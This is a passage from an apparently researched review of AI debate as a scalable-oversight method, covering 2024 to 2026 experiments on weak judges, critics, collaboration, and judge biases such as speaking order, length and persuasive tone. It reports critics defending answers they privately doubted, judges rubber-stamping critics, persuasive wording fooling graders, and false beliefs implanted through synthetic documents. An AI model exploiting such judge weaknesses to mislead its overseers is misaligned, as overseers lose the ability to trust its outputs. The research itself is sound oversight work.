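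The size of the gain depended heavily on how well the judge did without a critic. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a failing input. The Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. The researchers reran its verdicts with simpler instructions, with a stronger judge, and with both:

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate |
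|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Debate scored about the same every time, and the gap narrowed because consultancy improved. In the last row, the gap is no longer statistically significant. However, simpler instructions lowered the scores of the gpt-oss judge, which still gained nothing from debate.

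### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is without the critique, and the judge must check the critique rather than summarize it as testimony.

The first condition concerns the critic's lead over the judge in assessing answers, which predicted whether debate succeeded. Calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong assessments, the critic's macro-F1 was about 12 to 20 points above the judge's in the three successful pairings. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was less than a point ahead of one judge, Qwen3-4B, and about 6 points behind the other, gpt-oss-20B. All the debaters, including those in the failed pairings, were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability did not predict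 success.

To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked the answer itself, such as by tracing the program on an input. The three judges that benefited from debate had checked in 88% to 100% of their correct verdicts after consultancy and 91% to 100% after debate. The other two checked less often after debate, with the rate falling from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No human verified these labels, and one of the models Claude Opus assessed was from its own family, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is more reliable than any exact percentage.

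In one programming debate, the judge found an error by working through a test case. The task was to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The size of a branch is the number of points in it, including its starting point. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. The critic agreed that the program was correct. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total for three points is 5. It traced the code and found that the program would answer "Yes" and print a tree with a total of 5. It ruled that both the proposer and the critic were wrong.

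The critic's drafting notes may have helped the judge. While drafting its first speech, the critic noticed that the program would fail for two points, but decided to keep defending it because its instructions forbade changing position. The other participants could apparently see these notes, since the proposer's next speech answered a doubt that the critic's finished speech never raised.

Something similar happened in a debate about a grid puzzle. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but dismissed the problem and agreed with the answer. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, went back to the worked examples, found that the input appeared only once in each, and correctly rejected the answer. A judge who accepted the critic's conclusion would have been wrong in both debates. The critics were useful because they wrote down doubts that the judge could investigate.

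In another programming debate, the gpt-oss judge accepted a claim without checking it. The task was to count how many points on a grid must be blocked to seal off a disk of radius *n*. The proposer's program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which gives the right answer for the three examples in the problem but not in general. The critic correctly said the program was wrong, but based this on misreading the code as printing 4*n* and overlooking a line that handled a radius of zero.

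The judge noticed the misreading and accepted the program with 99% confidence. As its check, it presented a table of test cases. For a radius of 10, the table listed 64 as both the program's output and the correct answer, but the correct answer is 56. The judge had taken its "correct" figure from the proposer's formula, so the program could not fail the test. The judge needed to check the formula as well as the critic's objection, because the objection was false and checking it alone would have led to the same mistake.

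Critics can also mislead a judge who doesn't run the code. On the programming tasks, critics rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of their assessments, often based on a plausible but faulty trace. On the grid puzzles the figure was below 2%, probably because a false objection is harder to defend when several worked examples contradict it.

### Rebuttals and mathematics

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the three successful judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions, and their macro-F1 did not change significantly. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no net improvement.

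This agrees with the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which one round of debate worked as well as three. One critique is also cheaper for checking a single answer. With the larger Qwen pairing, the critique and verdict on the programming problems cost an estimated $21, compared with $58 for a full debate. These experiments did not train the debaters, so they don't show whether rebuttals, including extra rounds for weak judges, would be useful in training.

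Elasky and colleagues initially left out mathematics because its marking was misleading. In one trial debate, the critic endorsed a wrong final number without questioning the interpretation behind it. In another, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted an important step without proof. Marking only the final number would count the second verdict as a success despite that failure.

The researchers had already run into a similar problem with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. In an earlier experiment, debate had appeared to raise the judge's false positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw the answer alone. They traced this to faulty tests and instructions. The instructions for one task specified a date range that included both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should have counted as ten days, but the test required nine. They found quality problems in 646 of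 the 1,140 tasks.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added results on three sets of competition mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June, after improving the answer labels in one set. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 with four amounts of information.

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
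| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three pairings, though the gain was not statistically significant for the weakest pairing. But consultancy did worse than showing the judge the answer alone, because the proposer's one-sided defense persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with a critic than with the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate mostly undid the harm consultancy had caused.

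The three successful pairings on code and logic easily pass this harder test, since their macro-F1 was 15 to 19 points higher with debate than with the answer alone. The evidence that critics help weak judges is therefore strong for those pairings and much weaker for mathematics.

### Objections to the 2026 results

Julian Michael, who had worked on several of the earlier debate experiments, questioned whether this was debate. In a comment on the June results, he wrote that a critic who is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. He argued that research on overseeing untrusted models needs to test an adversarial setting, where a debater may benefit from misleading the judge.

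Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. At Zachary Kenton's suggestion, they had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They planned to train models under two reward schemes. In the first, a debater would gain or lose when the two disagreed, and both would be penalized if they agreed on a wrong answer. The second was the traditional scheme, in which one side's win is the other's loss.

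Another of their findings strengthens the objection. On the programming tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check for itself.

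This is hard to reconcile with their second condition. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge had copied the critic. The judge's written checks may be genuine but rarely change the outcome. If so, developers could get a similar benefit by using the critic's assessment without a judge. That would be fine with an honest critic, but debate is supposed to work even when the critic can't be trusted.

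Michael also worried that macro-F1 favored debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random acceptance at those rates gives macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, which cannot explain the 14-point gap between debate and consultancy.

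They also reported Youden's J, a measure that is 0 for any judge who accepts at random:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Debate had a significantly higher J than consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and task: the three successful ones on code and logic, and the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings on mathematics. Accuracy was also higher in those five, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The gains therefore appear under both measures, although their size depends on which is used.

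Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings. They call their two conditions a hypothesis because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. No pairing combined a superior critic with a judge who took claims on trust, or an inferior critic with a careful judge, so the results cannot show whether both conditions are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability alone might explain their success.

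Another commenter pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same developer, so they might interpret each other's output unusually well or have the same blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots more likely and said they would test judges and critics from different developers.

### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

If weak judges struggle to decide between two arguments, the debaters could try to reach agreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this idea in July 2026, drawing on methods that human mediators use. They selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The protocol has four steps:

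1. Each model gives its answer and its reasons.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific claim or step that they disagree about.
3. Each model reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have used five turns. The judge then reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

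In the comparison debates, both models had to keep defending their original answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered about 20% of the questions correctly on their own. Their average accuracy was 62.1% with collaboration, 57.0% with two independent consultants, and 49.2% with debate. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and question set, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was initially right about half the time.

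Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model of the judge. Suppose the judge always accepts an agreed answer and otherwise chooses between the two that remain. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = P(agree on the right answer) + P(still disagree) × q

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the correct side of a dispute. In debate the two sides always disagree, so accuracy equals *q*, which is about 50% for a very weak judge. With collaboration, accuracy depends mostly on how often the two models agree on the right answer.

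They also prove that collaboration will beat debate for a weak enough judge if the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof uses the Brier score, β, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Collaborators agree on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β. This bound exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625, and the lowest score reported for any model, even on its best-calibrated type of decision, was 0.068. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage for the models in the experiments, and the evidence for collaboration comes from the measured results.

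Those results are weak evidence of the judge's ability to oversee anyone, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, working together, agreed on a wrong answer to about 60% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Judges scored about 38% on the exam questions when the models collaborated, compared with 57% after reading two independent consultants.

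Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6% overall, slightly more than collaboration, but a real supervisor might not know which model is more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both collaboration and debate.

Whether collaboration worked better than debate seemed to depend on the judge's ability. The researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each question set. Collaboration led by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that better judges can learn from opposing arguments, while weaker ones find it easier to accept a conclusion the models reached together.

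This pattern comes only from the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pairing. The researchers left out the other pairing, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because its two judges were about equally capable. In that pairing, collaboration beat debate by 21.3 points on average.

### Which judges benefit most

The weakest judges have the most to gain from debate because they make the most mistakes alone, but they may also be the least able to recognize a good argument. The 2024 results fit both claims. Only a judge of intermediate ability did better with debate than alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters.

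The 2026 experiments show the same limits. When judging code, Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate, while Qwen3.5-35B gained a lot. Qwen3.5-122B, a stronger judge, gained much less than Qwen3.5-35B because it could already spot many of the errors without debate.

A judge's ability to solve a problem is a poor guide to whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while the gpt-oss-20B judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash could test a proposed rule against the worked examples even when it could not have found the rule itself. Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge is weak at finding answers but competent at checking them, and the critic is better at checking than the judge.

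Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this before relying on debate. A developer would use a small set of questions with known answers to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is practical for code, where tests can supply the answers. It is much harder for research plans or long projects, where a developer would most want a critic's help but has few reliable answers to test the critic on.

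## How the judge's earlier beliefs affect the verdict

A judge who can check an answer usually has some opinion about it before the debate begins, so high accuracy afterward may have little to do with the debate. For this reason, some researchers ask for the judge's answer both before and after the debate.

### Corrections and corruptions

A judge who changes its answer can make a correction, from wrong to right, or a corruption, from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions, divided by the number of debates, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, give an example without a separate judge, in which three copies of GLM-4.6 discussed 200 multiple-choice questions. The majority corrected 5 of its 48 wrong answers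 and corrupted 6 of its 152 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

How often a model changes its answer is a poor predictor of whether discussion helps it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, yet Llama's panels lost 8.5% of their right answers and Claude's lost 2.2%. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared single models' answers with panels' answers on three sets of questions. When the two differed, the panel's answer was right 29.6% to 54.3% of the time, depending on the set.

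Counts of corrections and corruptions also depend on where the judge starts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports more corruptions than corrections when models discussed questions with each other. A count like this doesn't reveal whether the models were easily misled or simply had more right answers to lose. It is more informative to calculate two rates: the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects, *c*, and the share of right answers that it loses, *k*. If *a* is the judge's accuracy before the debate, then

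accuracy after = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and debate raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Consider a judge who corrects 40% of its wrong answers and loses 10% of its right ones. Debate raises its accuracy from 50% to 65%, but lowers it from 90% to 85%. The break-even point is 80%. The judge responds to arguments in the same way in both cases, and only its starting accuracy differs.

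### Human judges

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) suggested measuring judges' beliefs to find out whether debate reduces the influence of those beliefs. Carro and colleagues did this in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Each pair contains a true statement that fits a true general view of the topic and a false statement that fits a false one.

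For example, one general view is that supersonic aircraft exist. The matching specific statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the United States only funded exploratory research and concluded that supersonic passenger flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each copy had to argue from the general view that matched its statement.

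The study analyzed 507 people across five conditions, two of which added group discussion. In the basic debate condition, 92 people each judged one debate. They stated their general view, chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. Roughly half held the false general view. Accuracy across all 92 rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a single Claude consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate condition.

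Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. They selected 121 claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Of their 68 judges, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. Judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy.

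The table gives the results of both studies, with the two rates calculated from the published figures.

| Study and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
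| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both studies, people corrected at least as large a share of their wrong answers after consultancy as after debate. Debate did better because people kept far more of their right answers. Consultants are good at changing people's minds whether they defend the truth or a falsehood. In the COVID-19 study, those who argued for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out disagreeing, and those who argued for a falsehood persuaded 51%. Overall, about 60% of the judges whose consultant disagreed with them switched sides, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance.

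Holding a false general view did not make people much harder to correct. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people with a false view corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers after debate, and people with a true view corrected 6 of 18. Accuracy rose more among people with a false view (from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with 61.7% to 70.2%) because they had more mistakes to correct. Similarly, in the COVID-19 study, skeptics corrected 46% of their wrong answers after debates and people with mainstream views corrected 43%.

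Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as greatest for mainstream judges, who were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for skeptics. But debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised skeptics' accuracy by 5.

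The strength of a belief seemed to matter more than its content. In the COVID-19 study, judges who were wrong before a debate corrected 61.5% of their mistakes if their confidence was 40 or less out of 100, 50.0% if it was moderate, and only 33.3% if it was above 70. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more from debate, but the difference was only about 4 points and not statistically significant.

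Neither experiment is conclusive. The 92 people in the debate condition started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some would have improved just by guessing again. However, if the 23 who switched answers had done so regardless of which answer was right, about 13 or 14 of the switches would have been corrections, and 19 were. Another problem is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. One general view they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which an informed judge could reasonably dispute.

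The comparison in the COVID-19 study has a different weakness. Participants completed the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each condition.

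Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's broader understanding. After reading a debate on one subtopic, 89 people answered a question about another subtopic of the same development, and 58.4% were right. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is close to the 57.6% for people asked about the subtopic they had read about. But the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so the 89 people may have done no better than guessing.

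### When the belief comes from the AI system

A supervisor may believe an answer because the AI under review has already given it. Recchia and colleagues had 106 people assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the answers were mostly but not always right. They stated a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate.

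Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, although the increase was larger when it was right. Several participants explained that they found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Half of the participants also received research questions from GPT-4 to guide their checking, but these did not improve their accuracy. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

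An opposing debater could in principle supply the contradiction that these people failed to find. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, roughly level with the model but not above it.

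### Whether humans correct themselves and models do not

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, doesn't fit well with the results for their five commercial models when the researchers assigned them no belief. The table uses the same debates as the human experiment, each shown in both speaking orders.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
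|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

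Of these models, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.044). Judged by accuracy alone, humans improved but most models did not.

GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than humans did and lost a smaller share of their right ones. Humans gained more accuracy mainly because they started out wrong on most questions, whereas the models probably knew many of the answers from their training data. If GPT-4o had started at the humans' 41.3% and still corrected and lost answers at its own rates, its accuracy would have risen to about 56%, almost as high as the humans'. If humans had started at GPT-4o's 86.4% and kept their own rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 82%. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained much less than the humans from the same starting point.

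This comparison is also limited because each model was wrong only 14 to 30 times, and many of these were probably the same question judged in both speaking orders. The questions a strong model gets wrong may also be harder than the ones most people get wrong, so a model that knew as little as the human judges might have different rates. The data don't show that models use debates better than people, but they also don't support the claim that people correct themselves and these models can't.

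The title fits the three small open models better. Debate lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8%, of Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and of Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's drop was significant. These judges often chose whichever side they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Choosing by order is more a failure to weigh the arguments than a refusal to give up a belief.

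Carro and colleagues compare this pattern to the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, in which debate helped judges least when they were much weaker than the debaters or just as capable. They call this interpretation tentative because humans and models differ in many ways besides capability. The judges with the largest gains aren't necessarily the best supervisors. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points but was still right far more often than the human judges.

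### Judges told what to believe

Because the models knew so many answers, Carro and colleagues also tried to give them beliefs to overcome by writing a general view into the judge's instructions. The view was true in half the runs and false in the other half. This brought the commercial models' average accuracy before the debate close to 50%.

| Judge | Told a true belief, before and after | Told a false belief, before and after | Wrong answers corrected with a false belief | Right answers lost with a false belief |
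|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91%, 93% | 13%, 8% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86%, 99% | 17%, 6% | 6 of 165 | 28 of 33 |
| GPT-4o | 90%, 95% | 18%, 27% | 42 of 163 | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99%, 100% | 6%, 8% | 12 of 186 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97%, 100% | 4%, 20% | 40 of 191 | 7 of 7 |

Averaged over judges with true and false beliefs, debate significantly raised accuracy for GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. Accuracy barely changed for the other three models. For two of these, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, debate made judges with a true belief more accurate and judges with a false belief less accurate, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

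GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it was assigned no belief, 26 of 27 when assigned a true one, and 6 of 165 when assigned a false one. Differences this large on the same set of debates suggest that the instruction decided the verdict, rather than a tendency to interpret arguments to suit what the model already believed.

The instructions made judges likely to side with their assigned belief. They told judges to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and to rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, without using general knowledge. A judge could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. But it had been told to ignore most of what it could have used to test those reasons, and the two fluent advocates contradicted each other, so siding with the assigned belief was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

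Obedience to the instructions would also explain why judges assigned a false belief changed so many right answers to wrong ones. Before the debate, a judge has to work out which specific statement fits its assigned view, and it sometimes picks one that doesn't. The debaters then argue openly from the two general views, which makes it obvious which statement fits each view. A judge that is only playing its assigned role will switch to the statement that fits, even if its earlier answer was right. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have seemed contradictory and that some results may reflect how models follow instructions.

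*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that a belief written into a prompt is not much like a real one. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, either through instructions or by further training on thousands of invented documents. With both methods, the model used most of the false facts in practical tasks. When another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the instructed model often abandoned the false fact, while the trained model usually kept it and argued back. The instructed model's internal activity also differed from its activity for facts it had genuinely learned.

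Many of the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues kept their assigned beliefs, while the instructed models studied by Slocum and colleagues often gave theirs up. The difference may be due to the order that Carro's judges received to stay in character. Using documents to train a false belief into a judge, then giving it ordinary judging instructions, would better test whether debate can correct a mistaken model. It would also be closer to the human experiments, in which people brought their own beliefs and were not told to defend them.

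Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs in the small open models by steering a model's internal activity toward the pattern it shows when playing a suitable character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. Steering alone produced the intended answer before the debate only 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for methods that included a written belief. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy with any of the methods, and Qwen's accuracy with a false written belief fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

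### Personas, and the risks of a single adviser

Assigned beliefs had a very different effect in the study by Rahman and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and had it judge the same claims. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Humans scored 70.1%, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%.

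The personas apparently did not improve accuracy by making the model think like the person it imitated. After debates, persona judges gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues don't explain why playing a person with ordinary and sometimes mistaken views made the model more accurate. Their result conflicts with Carro and colleagues' result, in which judges with assigned beliefs ended close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows.

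Debate also beat consultancy for every type of judge in the COVID-19 study, by as much as 19 points for Qwen. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. When Sonnet had no assigned belief, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy and 6.3 after debate. When it was assigned a belief, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% if the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% if the belief was false. Consultancy therefore corrected more false beliefs than debate did, but it also undid many true ones. This pattern is consistent with a judge that tends to defer to its only adviser.

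Rahman and colleagues found the same trade-off when they extended their model experiments to claims about climate change, with GPT-4o and Qwen as judges. A consultant who argued for the truth raised accuracy more than a debate did, but one who argued for a falsehood lowered it sharply. Qwen trusted weak consultants as much as strong ones. Debate gave steadier results with both judges, though GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge inclined to call claims true would have scored well regardless of the arguments.

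## Whether the judge follows the stronger argument or its delivery

Even a judge with no prior opinion may respond to things that have no bearing on the answer, such as which side spoke first or how confident each side sounded. Researchers test for this by keeping the content of the arguments fixed, changing one feature of their delivery, and counting how many verdicts change. The test works even when nobody knows the true answer, because two opposite verdicts on the same arguments cannot both be right. But a judge that never changes its verdict may be making the same mistake every time rather than following the stronger argument.

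### Speaking order

Yang, Hou and Yang ran this test on eight model judges in July 2026, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Each judge chose the better answer in 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, then chose again with the answers in the opposite order. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts. Four releases of a stronger model, MiniMax-M2, changed 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957 across the eight), but even the best changed some.

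When one answer in each pair is known to be better, a verdict that changes with the order of the answers means the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other. If *f* is the share of verdicts that change, the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 1 − *f*/2. That limit is 84% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 93% for MiniMax-M2.7, which changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was only 46.3%, so it must have been wrong in both orders on roughly 38% of the pairs, which lowered its accuracy more than the effect of order did.

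The judges in that audit compared finished answers. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested something closer to a debate in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges and had four models write arguments for both parties. Twenty judge set-ups then decided who should win. Some of these used the same model with more or less time to reason. For cases argued by GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, the researchers also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The table shows five of the 20 set-ups.

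| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts for the party presented first | Repeat runs giving the judge's usual verdict, without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

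The last column is a check on randomness, because a model can give different verdicts on identical input. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability *p*, two separate runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is about 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the 18.1% of verdicts that changed when the order did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it is about 15%, so chance alone could explain its 11.2%. The comparison is rough, since *p* varies between cases and the repeat runs included no arguments. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had a larger effect than randomness for almost every judge, but their figures don't establish this for Gemini.

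A judge with little average preference for either position can still be inconsistent. GPT-5-nano chose the first party 51.3% of the time, yet reversing the order changed more than half of its verdicts. Of the 20 set-ups, three had a significant preference for the first party and five for the second. No single correction would suit them all, so it is safer to run every debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did.

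Swapping the order of the speeches is easy when debaters write simultaneously, but it would make a sequential debate incoherent. Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech after the proposer's, even when the two had written simultaneously. A judge that tended to side with the last speaker would have followed the critic more often, which may account for some of the close agreement between judges and critics in those experiments.

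### Length, tone and confidence

Yang and colleagues also padded answers with a fixed passage of harmless, generic text. Their measure of bias toward longer answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. As with order, the stronger judges were less biased but still showed some bias.

In a real debate, a longer speech usually contains more arguments, and judges differ in how they respond to that. When one side in the legal cases made more separate arguments than the other, the four Qwen judges sided with it 55% to 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time. The number of arguments may not be the cause, since some positions have more arguments in their favor. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds, which also lengthen a debate, did not make model judges more accurate, so they suspected that the extra rounds favor the debater defending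 the wrong answer.

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether tone sways a judge, because persuasive language cannot make a wrong solution right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judge models on six sets of math problems. All 14 often gave incorrect solutions higher scores when the solutions contained persuasive language. The effect persisted when judges compared two solutions.

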